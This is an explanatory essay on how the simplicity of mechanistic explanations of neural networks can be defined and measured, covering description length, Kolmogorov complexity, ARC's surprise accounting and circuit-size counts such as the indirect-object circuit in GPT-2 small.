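# How to define the simplicity of a mechanistic explanation of a neural network, and why it is hard to measure

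## What is a mechanistic explanation, and what could make one simpler than another?

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes how the network's internal parts and their interactions produce its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for such explanations, mostly in language models. They can inspect every number inside the network and repeat any experiment exactly, which few other scientists can do, but they usually lack an explanation short enough to be useful. They therefore prefer simpler explanations, though their several ways of measuring simplicity do not always agree.

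### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation. Its weights are numbers that are learned during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes when turning an input into an output, so they change from input to input. The calculation runs in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before it.

A network with one input, x, and six neurons is small enough to write out in full. Each neuron multiplies x by an input weight, and its activation is the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network then multiplies each activation by an output weight and adds up the products.

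| Neuron | Input weight | Output weight | Activation at x = 3 | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.125 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

For x = 3 the output is 3. For x = −2 the first three neurons have activation 0, the other three have activations 2, 6 and 1, and the output is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2. The network computes the absolute value of x.

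Language models do arithmetic of this kind on a vastly larger scale, nearly all of them in the transformer architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token. In every layer two kinds of component add to that list. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which is a block of neurons much like the six above, transforms what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

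h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Each component only adds to the stream, so the stream's final state is its starting state plus the components' contributions, which researchers can study one at a time.

Single neurons are awkward units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each represent one property of the input, such as a mention of the colour blue. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into finding such a direction. For example, a direction that pushes a model towards refusing requests may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

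A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour. In a well-known example, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, so that the model predicts "C" after "A B C A B". The usual test of a circuit is ablation, removing or overwriting a component to see whether the behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues define two scores based on ablation. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the component is ablated, and sufficiency is the share that remains when everything else is ablated. In the six-neuron network, with the size of the output as the measure of performance, setting neuron 3 to zero at x = 3 cuts the output from 3 to 1.5. Its necessity and sufficiency are both 0.5 at that input, but at x = −2 the same ablation does not change the output.

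### Faithful to the outputs or to the steps

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the network itself, not the software around it. It must refer to things that exist inside the network. It must go step by step from cause to effect without gaps, and it must make predictions that could turn out false.

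An explanation can meet all four and still be wrong, so researchers also ask how faithful it is, in two senses. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation gives the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness concerns the internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the extent to which the explanation's intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer, over a stated distribution of inputs. "Square x, then take the positive square root" matches the six-neuron network's outputs perfectly but gets the steps wrong, because the network never squares anything.

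*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) uses the same distinction and adds that faithfulness may be approximate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a stronger claim, that a network which generalises well contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour, and that explanatory faithfulness is closeness to that ideal. They argue, by analogy with the success of science, that the network's success on new data would otherwise be a miracle. The analogy is limited support for so strong a claim, and one can compare intermediate values with activations without accepting it.

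### A complete explanation that helps nobody

Every network already has a perfectly faithful explanation: its computational trace, the record of every arithmetic step on a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation". If faithfulness were all that mattered, there would be nothing left to discover. For the six-neuron network at x = 3, the trace has six multiplications, six comparisons with zero, six more multiplications and five additions. Those 23 lines amount to a formal proof that the output is 3, but x = 4 requires 23 new lines. For a language model with billions of weights, the trace runs to billions of lines for every token.

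In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) identify what is wrong with the trace by scoring it against a list of "explanatory virtues", properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science.

| Virtue | What it requires | The trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High probability for the data already seen | Has it |
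| Precision | Narrow, risky predictions | Has it |
| Falsifiability | Clear predictions that could fail | Has it |
| Consistency | No internal contradiction | Has it |
| Unification | One account of many observations together | Lacks it: every input has its own trace |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description or a short program | Lacks it: no compression of the weights |
| Fruitfulness | Success on data not yet seen | Lacks it |
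| Hard-to-varyness | No easy change that leaves it just as good | Lacks it: small changes to single weights rarely matter |
| Lawfulness | Appeal to general principles | Lacks it |

Anyone who has the weights can produce a correct trace for a new input by running the network again. The old trace contributes nothing to this, so the new trace's correctness does not make the old one fruitful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be falsifiable and to give a step-by-step causal account. Among explanations that meet both conditions, they rank simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness as the most important virtues. They define an explanation E as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log Acc(E) − k(E), where Acc is accuracy and k is a measure of complexity. Their framework therefore counts complexity twice, under simplicity and under hard-to-varyness.

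k has no settled definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer three candidates: the number of entities in the explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They accept that these measures may rank explanations differently, and they call the choice among them an open question for interpretability. They still prefer the last two. Their scoring rubric gives a method full credit for using either one but only partial credit for counting entities, on the ground that it is often unclear what counts as one entity.

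### A simple network, a simple function and a simple explanation

The six-neuron network, the function it computes and an explanation of it all differ in simplicity. These three kinds of simplicity are easy to confuse.

The network computes a very simple function, the absolute value, but is not itself simple. It uses twelve weights in no obvious pattern, while two neurons with input weights 1 and −1, and output weights of 1, would compute the same function. A network with 600 neurons could also compute it.

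An explanation of the six-neuron network might go like this. Neurons 1 to 3 are active only when x is positive. Multiplying each one's two weights together gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so together the three neurons pass x through unchanged. Neurons 4 to 6 are active only when x is negative. Their products are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and together they pass through −x. This explanation is short even though the network is untidy, and it would be barely longer with 300 neurons on each side. Unlike the description "absolute value", it also includes how the network computes its output.

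A simple function is therefore poor evidence of a simple network. Someone who saw only the outputs and guessed the two-neuron design would have the simpler hypothesis, but it would be false. The network's size limits how long an explanation needs to be, because at worst one can list the weights and the rule for running them, but it doesn't set a minimum length.

### Few things or few words

Philosophers have argued about simplicity for centuries without agreeing on one meaning. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, describes the razor as a variety of principles that all treat simplicity as a virtue in a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes parsimony, which is how few things or kinds of thing a theory postulates, from elegance, which is how few and how concise its basic principles are.

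Assuming fewer things and keeping the statement simple are goals that typically conflict. When astronomers postulated Neptune, which nobody had yet observed, they added a planet to their account of the solar system, but they could then explain the irregular orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of motion. Similarly, the explanation of the six-neuron network introduces two groups of neurons that appear nowhere in the network's design, which makes the statement much shorter.

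Parsimony can mean having few things or having few kinds of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity* gives the example of twelve rabbits on a lawn, which are many things of one kind. The computational trace has a huge number of steps, but it is about as parsimonious in kinds as an explanation can be, since it contains only multiplication, addition and comparison with zero.

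Philosophers who appeal to Occam's razor usually mean that an explanation should posit fewer kinds of things, but interpretability researchers mostly count individual things. For example, they judge sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, partly by how few features are active at once. David Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saw no presumption whatever in favour of fewer things of the same kind. Daniel Nolan's reply to Lewis gives the researchers a little support. In the 1930s, physicists explained a missing half-unit of spin by positing one new particle rather than ten particles with a twentieth of a unit each. The single particle was the better explanation because it also accounted for why no experiment had ever come up short by a twentieth.

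Elegance also has a weakness, because it depends on the notation. The function above is |x| in a notation with a sign for absolute value, but max(0, x) + max(0, −x) in one that has only addition and "the larger of". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that information theory can partly answer this objection.

People may prefer a simpler theory because it is easier to work with or because it is more likely to be true. The second reason needs far more justification. Sober has long argued that no general justification exists and that each field must supply its own. For neural networks, that would mean showing that training tends to produce mechanisms with short descriptions. The six-neuron network is a reminder that training need not produce such mechanisms.

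### Four yardsticks and a condition on using them

Researchers measure the simplicity of explanations in four main ways, and the small network gives a first idea of each.

- **Bits.** How long is the explanation in a stated code?
- **Component counts.** How many parts does it involve? The answer here is two if the parts are groups and six if they are neurons.
- **Cost of checking.** Confirming with traces that the network returns the absolute value on a million inputs takes 23 million operations. With the explanation by groups, one checks the signs of six weights and two sums of three products, and the result holds for every input.
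- **Human understanding.** Can people predict the network's outputs better with the explanation than without it?

An explanation that is simple by one measure may not be simple by another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original, but it is not obvious that it helps anyone understand the data better. Ease of understanding also varies from person to person. Henri Poincaré remarked that "everyone calls simple what he finds easy to understand, according to his habits".

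We can't use any of the four to compare two explanations until we decide what the explanations have to get right. If the inputs are all negative, "it returns −x" describes the outputs perfectly, and the explanation can leave out half the neurons, but it fails on any positive input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs. If the explanation must match the outputs on all inputs, it becomes "absolute value". If it must also match the internal steps at the level of the two groups, it takes a few sentences, and if it must match every neuron's activation, it has to include all six input weights. Each requirement makes the explanation longer, but the added length doesn't make it a worse explanation.

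Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." At the suggestion of Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, they add that one must also state the metric of precision. The choice of metric matters even in the small network. Omitting neuron 1 reduces the output for positive inputs to 0.8x, an error of 20 per cent, but doesn't affect the output for negative inputs. If half the inputs are negative, the average error is 10 per cent. With a limit of 15 per cent, the five-neuron explanation is therefore precise enough if the metric is average error, but not if it is worst-case error.

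Once the level and the metric are fixed, one can ask which explanation is simpler. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead recommend letting simplicity and accuracy both vary and plotting one against the other. One explanation is then clearly better than another if it is better on one axis and no worse on the other. If one is simpler and the other more accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

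Statisticians face this problem when they fit curves to data, and their rules weigh simplicity against fit differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two leading rules, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. With k adjustable parameters and n data points, the Akaike criterion subtracts k/n from the average log-likelihood, and the Bayesian criterion subtracts k log(n)/(2n). At a thousand data points, the Bayesian penalty for each extra parameter is about three and a half times the Akaike penalty. Some philosophers argue that the rules don't conflict, because the Akaike criterion aims at accurate prediction and the Bayesian criterion at probable truth. Thomas Kuhn thought the weight a scientist gives to simplicity was a matter of taste. Statisticians who use either criterion at least agree to count adjustable parameters, while interpretability researchers have not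 agreed on what to count.

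## How can the simplicity of an explanation be measured in bits?

Bits are the most general unit for measuring simplicity because they can encode anything, including rules, tables and lists of exceptions. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* proposes description length as an objective for improving explanations, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods already aim for some kind of short description. An explanation's length in bits is defined only once a code for writing it has been chosen.

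### Codes and what a message costs

A code assigns each possible message a codeword, which is a string of zeros and ones. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives a code for four messages: A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. This is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can split a stream of bits into codewords without spaces between them. For example, the stream 0111010110 can only mean A, D, A, B, C.

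Short codewords are scarce. Once 0 stands for A, every other codeword has to begin with 1, so A has used up half of all possible strings. A codeword of length l uses up a share of 2^(−l), and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. This limit is Kraft's inequality:

Σ 2^(−l) ≤ 1

In the example, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1, so no codeword is left for a fifth message. Conversely, for any list of lengths whose shares add up to at most 1, some prefix code has exactly those lengths.

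A sensible sender gives the short codewords to the common messages. Bédard's illustration is a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. Numbering the horses in binary takes 3 bits per race. Codewords of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6 bits take 2 bits on average, and no prefix code does better. In general the average is lowest when each codeword's share equals the probability p of its message. Setting 2^(−l) = p gives

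l = −log2 p

A message with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to send, and one with probability 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. When the formula gives a fraction, a sender can come very close to it by encoding many messages together.

The formula also works in reverse, so choosing the lengths implicitly chooses probabilities. For example, a 10-bit codeword suits a message that occurs about once in 1,000 times. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a description language as any assignment of lengths to rules that satisfies Kraft's inequality. Under this inequality, at most 2^k rules can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so no language can make every explanation short.

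### An explanation and its corrections

Suppose Alice and Bob both have a list of inputs to a network, and Alice wants to send Bob the outputs. She could simply list them. Alternatively she could send a rule that predicts the outputs, followed by whatever Bob needs to correct the rule's mistakes. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, use this story to introduce the two-part code, whose total length is

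L(explanation) + L(behaviour given explanation)

L(explanation) is −log2 of the probability the agreed code assigns to the rule in advance. L(behaviour given explanation) is −log2 of the probability the rule assigns to the actual outputs. Under the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best explanation is the one with the lowest sum of these two lengths.

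Suppose a network answers yes or no on 1,000 inputs, so listing its answers takes 1,000 bits. A crude rule takes 50 bits to state and gets 990 answers right. A full description must also give the number of exceptions, which takes 10 bits, and identify the ten inputs. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to pick ten inputs from 1,000, so identifying them takes another 78 bits. The total is 138 bits. An elaborate rule takes 200 bits and makes no mistakes. Its total is 210 bits, including 10 to report that there are no exceptions, so the crude rule gives the shorter description. But with 10,000 inputs and the same error rates, the crude rule's total rises to about 867 bits, while the elaborate rule's is only 213. When there is more behaviour to explain, a longer rule can still give a shorter total description.

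The principle removes the need to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, because a bit of explanation always counts the same as a bit of correction. This weighting works for someone who wants to transmit the outputs in few bits, but less well for a safety researcher if the ten exceptions are the only inputs on which the network does something dangerous.

The alternative is to fix an allowed error and look for the shortest explanation within it. For either number of inputs, this method selects the crude rule if the allowed error is 1 per cent and the elaborate rule if it is zero.

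Yang and colleagues study the zero-error version, which picks the shortest rule that agrees with every observed output. A rule that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs passes n random tests with probability (1 − ε)^n. Since few rules are short, it is unlikely that any short rule with a high error rate passes every test. If the chosen rule is k bits long, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For a 100-bit rule that fits 10,000 random inputs, the error rate is below about 0.74 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

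Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, prove a similar result for the shortest network that fits a dataset exactly. Their code for the weights stores a repeated run of bits only once, with a count of the repetitions. If the data are n random whole numbers up to N, each labeled as prime or not prime, the shortest network that fits them misclassifies a new number with probability of order (ln N)/n, although nothing in its design concerns primes.

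These guarantees cover only new inputs from the same source, and only behavioural faithfulness, not the network's internal steps.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, has a version of the two-part total that takes the mechanism into account. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the formula

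total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the sum of −log2 of the probability of each thing about the mechanism that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to hold. The surprise given the explanation is −log2 of the probability of the behaviour, assuming the explanation holds.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND gate returns TRUE when both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate swaps TRUE and FALSE. The circuit's top and bottom halves receive the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines their outputs. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Some of the wires have NOT gates, apparently placed at random, but the circuit outputs TRUE whatever the inputs.

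Eight binary inputs have 2^8 = 256 combinations. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each combination, so the behaviour takes 256 bits to describe.

The final gate is an OR, which is the easiest thing to notice. It returns FALSE only when both halves do, which happens on a quarter of random inputs. Each TRUE now takes −log2 0.75, or 0.415, bits to encode, so all 256 take 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND adds 1 bit, for a total of 107.25.

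The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate. Further along, either both wires have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, including the two wires into the final gate, and the pattern allows two arrangements for each pair, so describing the NOT gates this way takes 15 bits.

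The number of bits the pattern saves depends on how far its effect reaches through the network. At the inputs, counterpart wires always carry opposite values, a correlation of −1. The gate types are still unknown, so two counterpart gates are equally likely to be of different types or the same type. If the types differ, the gates' outputs stay opposite. If the types match, the outputs are uncorrelated when averaged over ANDs and ORs. The correlation therefore halves at each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. This makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, so the final OR returns TRUE with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. Encoding the 256 outputs now takes 91.17 bits and the explanation takes 16, for a total of 107.17. Including the pattern added 15 bits to the explanation and saved 15.08 bits on the outputs.

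Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven pairs of gates, so this adds 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" is the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so paired gates with opposite inputs give opposite outputs. This holds at every layer, so the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half. One of them is always TRUE, and so is the final OR. The behaviour is no longer surprising at all, and the total is 23 bits.

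| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the 256 outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR gate and the NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All of these and the AND/OR pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT pattern is almost useless by itself because the unknown gates scramble most of the opposition before it reaches the end. The AND/OR pattern would be even less useful by itself. Without opposite values at the start, it produces no opposition at the end, so it would add 7 bits and save none, raising the total to 114.25. Together, the two patterns add 22 bits and save 106. Someone who looks for patterns one at a time, and keeps only those that noticeably shorten the total, will probably stop at 107 bits.

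An ordinary two-part code for the outputs would be much shorter, since "always TRUE" takes only a few bits and needs no corrections. But it wouldn't explain why this circuit behaves as it does. Surprise accounting holds the circuit fixed and requires an explanation based on its gates.

ARC can be confident that 23 bits is about the minimum because it built the circuit. It chose the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half and joined them with an OR gate. Choosing every gate in such a circuit at random would produce the whole pattern about once in 2^23, or 8.4 million, attempts. ARC's general test compares the total surprise with the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

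### When a lookup table is good enough

A lookup table lists each input with its output. For the circuit it would take 256 bits, far more than 23. Networks that memorise facts are a harder case, because a table may accurately describe what they do. ARC counts a table as a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. This is true of the table for a network that has memorised 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no answers. If the answers follow a pattern and the network uses it, an explanation that includes the pattern may well have a lower total than the table. For a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure whose outputs are designed to look random, ARC expects no explanation to do better than treating the outputs as random.

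So a high total need not mean there is a lot to understand. ARC points out in a later account of its research that a random string has close to the longest possible description, though "it's random" conveys everything important about it. The length of the part of a description that captures structure and leaves out noise is called its "sophistication". *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for an observer with limited computing time. In a two-part code, L(explanation) measures an explanation's simplicity better than the total does, and the total is useful for judging whether the explanation is worth having.

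### Forty bits for a trained network

The circuit was designed rather than trained, and its designer knew the answer. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies surprise accounting to small trained networks. The smallest one it works through has ten weights. Given two numbers, it outputs which is the second largest, meaning the smaller, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

The explanation divides the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. Within each region, the network multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results. Confirming the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value, takes 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in four of the regions takes 4 bits. In the other two regions, the coefficients have to be equal to within about 1 part in 2^11, and each of these coincidences adds 11 bits. The total is about 40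 bits.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. It judges that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard. This judgement is informal because nobody has measured how many bits of selection the training applied. The size of the weights gives only an upper bound of 320 bits, at 32 bits per weight, which is far above 40.

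The method also scales poorly, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and checking them one by one would soon take more bits than the weights themselves. ARC reports that it more or less understands a network with 32 weights. As of January 2026, it had not managed to understand one with 432 weights. It could describe five of that network's sixteen hidden neurons, but could not use those descriptions to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

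### Who sets the prices?

Specifying the final OR gate took 1 bit because ARC considered only two types of gate and assumed they were equally likely. If the circuit's designer could have chosen among six equally likely types, it would take log2 6, or 2.6 bits. If the explanation also had to identify which of the 15 gates was the OR gate, that would add 3.9 bits. And if 50% of the designer's circuits consisted of a random half, its negated copy and an OR gate, the full explanation would take 1 bit instead of 23, because it would only have to state that the circuit is of that kind.

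Each of these codes is valid for a different family of circuits that one might have expected to see, and the circuit itself does not determine which family to use. Shaw and colleagues identify the same problem with two-part codes in general, because the minimum length depends on a choice of prior probabilities that may be arbitrary.

The choice of description language often matters little for prediction. Yang and colleagues show that if a rule is never more than C times as long in one language as in another, switching to the first language multiplies the description-length term in the error guarantee by at most C. But switching may also change which rule is selected, and the two rules may agree on every observed input and disagree elsewhere. This matters to someone who wants to know which rule the network follows, though not to someone who only wants accurate predictions on familiar inputs.

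### Kolmogorov complexity and the constant

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to make the choice of language matter less. They allowed a description to be any computer program. In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is

K(x) = min { length of p : program p outputs x }

The programming language still has to be fixed, but the invariance theorem limits the difference it makes. For any two general-purpose languages there is a constant c such that, for every x,

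|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a Python program that runs LISP programs. Putting this interpreter in front of any LISP program gives a Python program with the same output, so the shortest Python program for x is never longer than the shortest LISP program for x plus the interpreter. The interpreter's length does not depend on x. A Python interpreter written in LISP proves the other half of the theorem in the same way.

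The choice of language probably matters little for long objects. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) quotes Kolmogorov's 1965 guess that complexity estimates from different reasonable languages would "converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", meaning that they would differ by only hundreds of bits. He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is, for practical purposes, a definite number.

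But a constant of hundreds of bits is far larger than the 23-bit explanation of ARC's circuit. If the constant between LISP and Python is 200 bits, switching from LISP to Python could lengthen one explanation by up to 200 bits and shorten its rival by up to 200. The theorem therefore guarantees that both languages rank the two explanations in the same order only if their lengths in LISP differ by more than 400 bits, which rules out any guarantee for explanations of 23 and 60 bits.

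It is also easy to build a language that favours a particular answer. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to do this by adding to an existing language one very short program that outputs a chosen string. For example, the program "0" could output the 60-bit explanation, and "1" followed by any program from the old language could do whatever that program did before. The new language is as powerful as the old one, but the 60-bit explanation now takes 1 bit and the 23-bit explanation takes 24. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for any given sequence, there is some machine on which that sequence has minimal complexity.

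Researchers can guard against this kind of cheating by agreeing on a language before they see the explanations, but the choice of language is still a convention. The choice matters less when explanations are long. Shaw and colleagues prove that there are "universal" two-part codes, whose shortest total length exceeds any other code's by at most a constant, and they note that the constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex. An explanation of an entire language model might run to millions of bits, so a difference of a few hundred would hardly matter, but it could matter for an explanation of a single small circuit.

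Even in an agreed language, the shortest program that outputs a network's weights may explain very little. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned only by playing against itself. In principle, as ARC observes, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce it. Such a program would be short, but running it would mean repeating the entire training. It would also fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for a mechanistic explanation, because it refers to nothing inside the trained network. Description length can therefore rank mechanistic explanations, but it cannot distinguish them from other short descriptions.

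### Why any measured length is an upper bound

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Bédard's proof is based on an old paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in fewer than twenty syllables. If someone had a program for computing K, they could build it into a larger program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each and outputs the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. If the larger program takes 10,000 bits, plus about 40 to write down the number one million, then a program of roughly 10,040 bits outputs a string that, by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can output, so the program for computing K cannot exist.

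Finding the shortest program that outputs a given string is hard because some programs never stop. One can try every program shorter than the best one found so far, but some will still be running however long one waits, and there is no general way to tell whether they will eventually stop and output the right string. A longer search can therefore find a shorter program without ever showing that it is the shortest. Mathematical proof can't always settle the question either. Chaitin showed that every consistent system of axioms has a limit, and the system cannot prove that the shortest program for any particular string is longer than that limit.

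Researchers can avoid the impossibility result by restricting themselves to a narrower language, such as patterns of gates, or to programs that must stop within a set time. They still have to search for the shortest description, and the search can end with one that is far too long. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to report whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, using a training objective that directly rewarded a short total description. Training from random weights produced a network whose weights took 2.8 million bits to describe. When the researchers set the weights by hand, with the help of a compiler, they needed only about 870 bits. Both networks were perfect on the training data, but on test sequences that required generalising to new lengths, the hand-built network stayed perfect while the trained one got 60.4 per cent right. Without the hand-built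 network, the best available measure of the task's complexity would have been 2.8 million bits, which is more than 3,000 times too high.

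## Does an explanation with fewer components count as simpler?

Most researchers who look for circuits judge simplicity by counting parts, usually attention heads or the connections between components, and prefer the circuit with fewer. The count depends on the researcher's choices, although it looks more objective than a description length in bits because it needs no code or prior probabilities. Depending on those choices, the circuit for one behaviour in one network can have nine parts or more than a thousand.

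### How researchers find a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for finding a circuit. Researchers pick a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out and a metric for it. They choose the units, such as heads or neurons. Then they ablate units or connections one at a time and keep those that matter to the measured behaviour.

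Their program ACDC automates the last step. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are components. Because every component adds to the residual stream, an edge runs from each component to every later one that can take its output as input. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, overwriting one edge at a time with the value that the edge carries on a "corrupted" prompt, which is similar to the original but does not require the behaviour. If overwriting an edge increases the distance between the output probabilities and the full network's by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge. The remaining edges are the circuit. ACDC tries each edge only once, and in one of the tests the order in which it tried them changed the result.

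### Twenty-six heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It assigns the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. They traced this behaviour to 26 of the heads, in seven classes, which together find the names, rule out the repeated one and output the other.

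They measured performance by the logit difference, the gap between the scores the network gives to the two names, which averages 3.56 for the full network. They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated names. The logit difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance. They left the twelve MLPs running and did not count them as part of the circuit, although the network cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first are ablated.

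A circuit can match the network's outputs and still contain idle parts. Wang and colleagues therefore tested for minimality. A circuit C is minimal in their sense if, for every component v in it, there is some set K of other components for which this number is large:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

Here F is the average logit difference, and C \ K is the circuit with K ablated. Removing v must change F once K is ablated.

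The test includes the set K because networks contain backup components. Suppose a circuit has two identical chains of components, and either chain alone produces a logit difference of 4. Removing one component from the first chain changes nothing, because the second chain still works. But if the second chain has already been ablated, removing the same component cuts the logit difference from 4 to 0. Every component in both chains therefore passes the test, so the two chains together count as minimal, even though either one alone is half the size and gives the same outputs.

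Wang and colleagues want both chains in the explanation because the network uses both. They call this requirement completeness, meaning that the circuit and the network should still behave alike after removing the same components from each. In GPT-2 small, three heads normally copy the right name to the output, but ablating all three lowers the logit difference by only 5 per cent because backup heads take over. The circuit's 26 heads include eight of these backups.

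All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but the bar was low enough that the weakest head passed by changing the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value. A reduced circuit of 13 heads matched the network's outputs about as well as the full 26. It did worse on completeness when the researchers removed heads at random or a class at a time. When they searched for the removals that most increased the difference between circuit and network, both circuits failed about equally badly. The 13 heads are the simpler explanation of the outputs on ordinary sentences, but they are a poor guide to what happens when heads are removed.

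### The same circuit in heads and in edges

Conmy and colleagues had to rewrite this circuit as a list of edges to compare it with ACDC's results. They added the MLPs and divided each head into its query, key and value inputs, which determine what the head looks for, where it finds a match and what it copies. The circuit went from 26 heads to 1,041 of the network's roughly 33,000 edges.

The size of the circuit ACDC returns depends on τ. At τ = 0.0575, with heads left whole, it returned a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26. At τ = 0.00398, with heads divided, it returned 443 edges, some of them attached to heads that Wang and colleagues did not describe. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) reports circuits of between 30 and 1,000 edges for the same task, and notes that the larger ones are generally more faithful but harder to interpret.

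Changing the required level of faithfulness can reverse which of two circuits is smaller. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an attacker disturbs the network's inputs and the network learns to predict well anyway. Both copies got more than 99 per cent of the indirect-object sentences right. Elimadi then ranked the edges in each copy by importance and recorded how many were needed to reach each level of faithfulness to the outputs.

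| Faithfulness required | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
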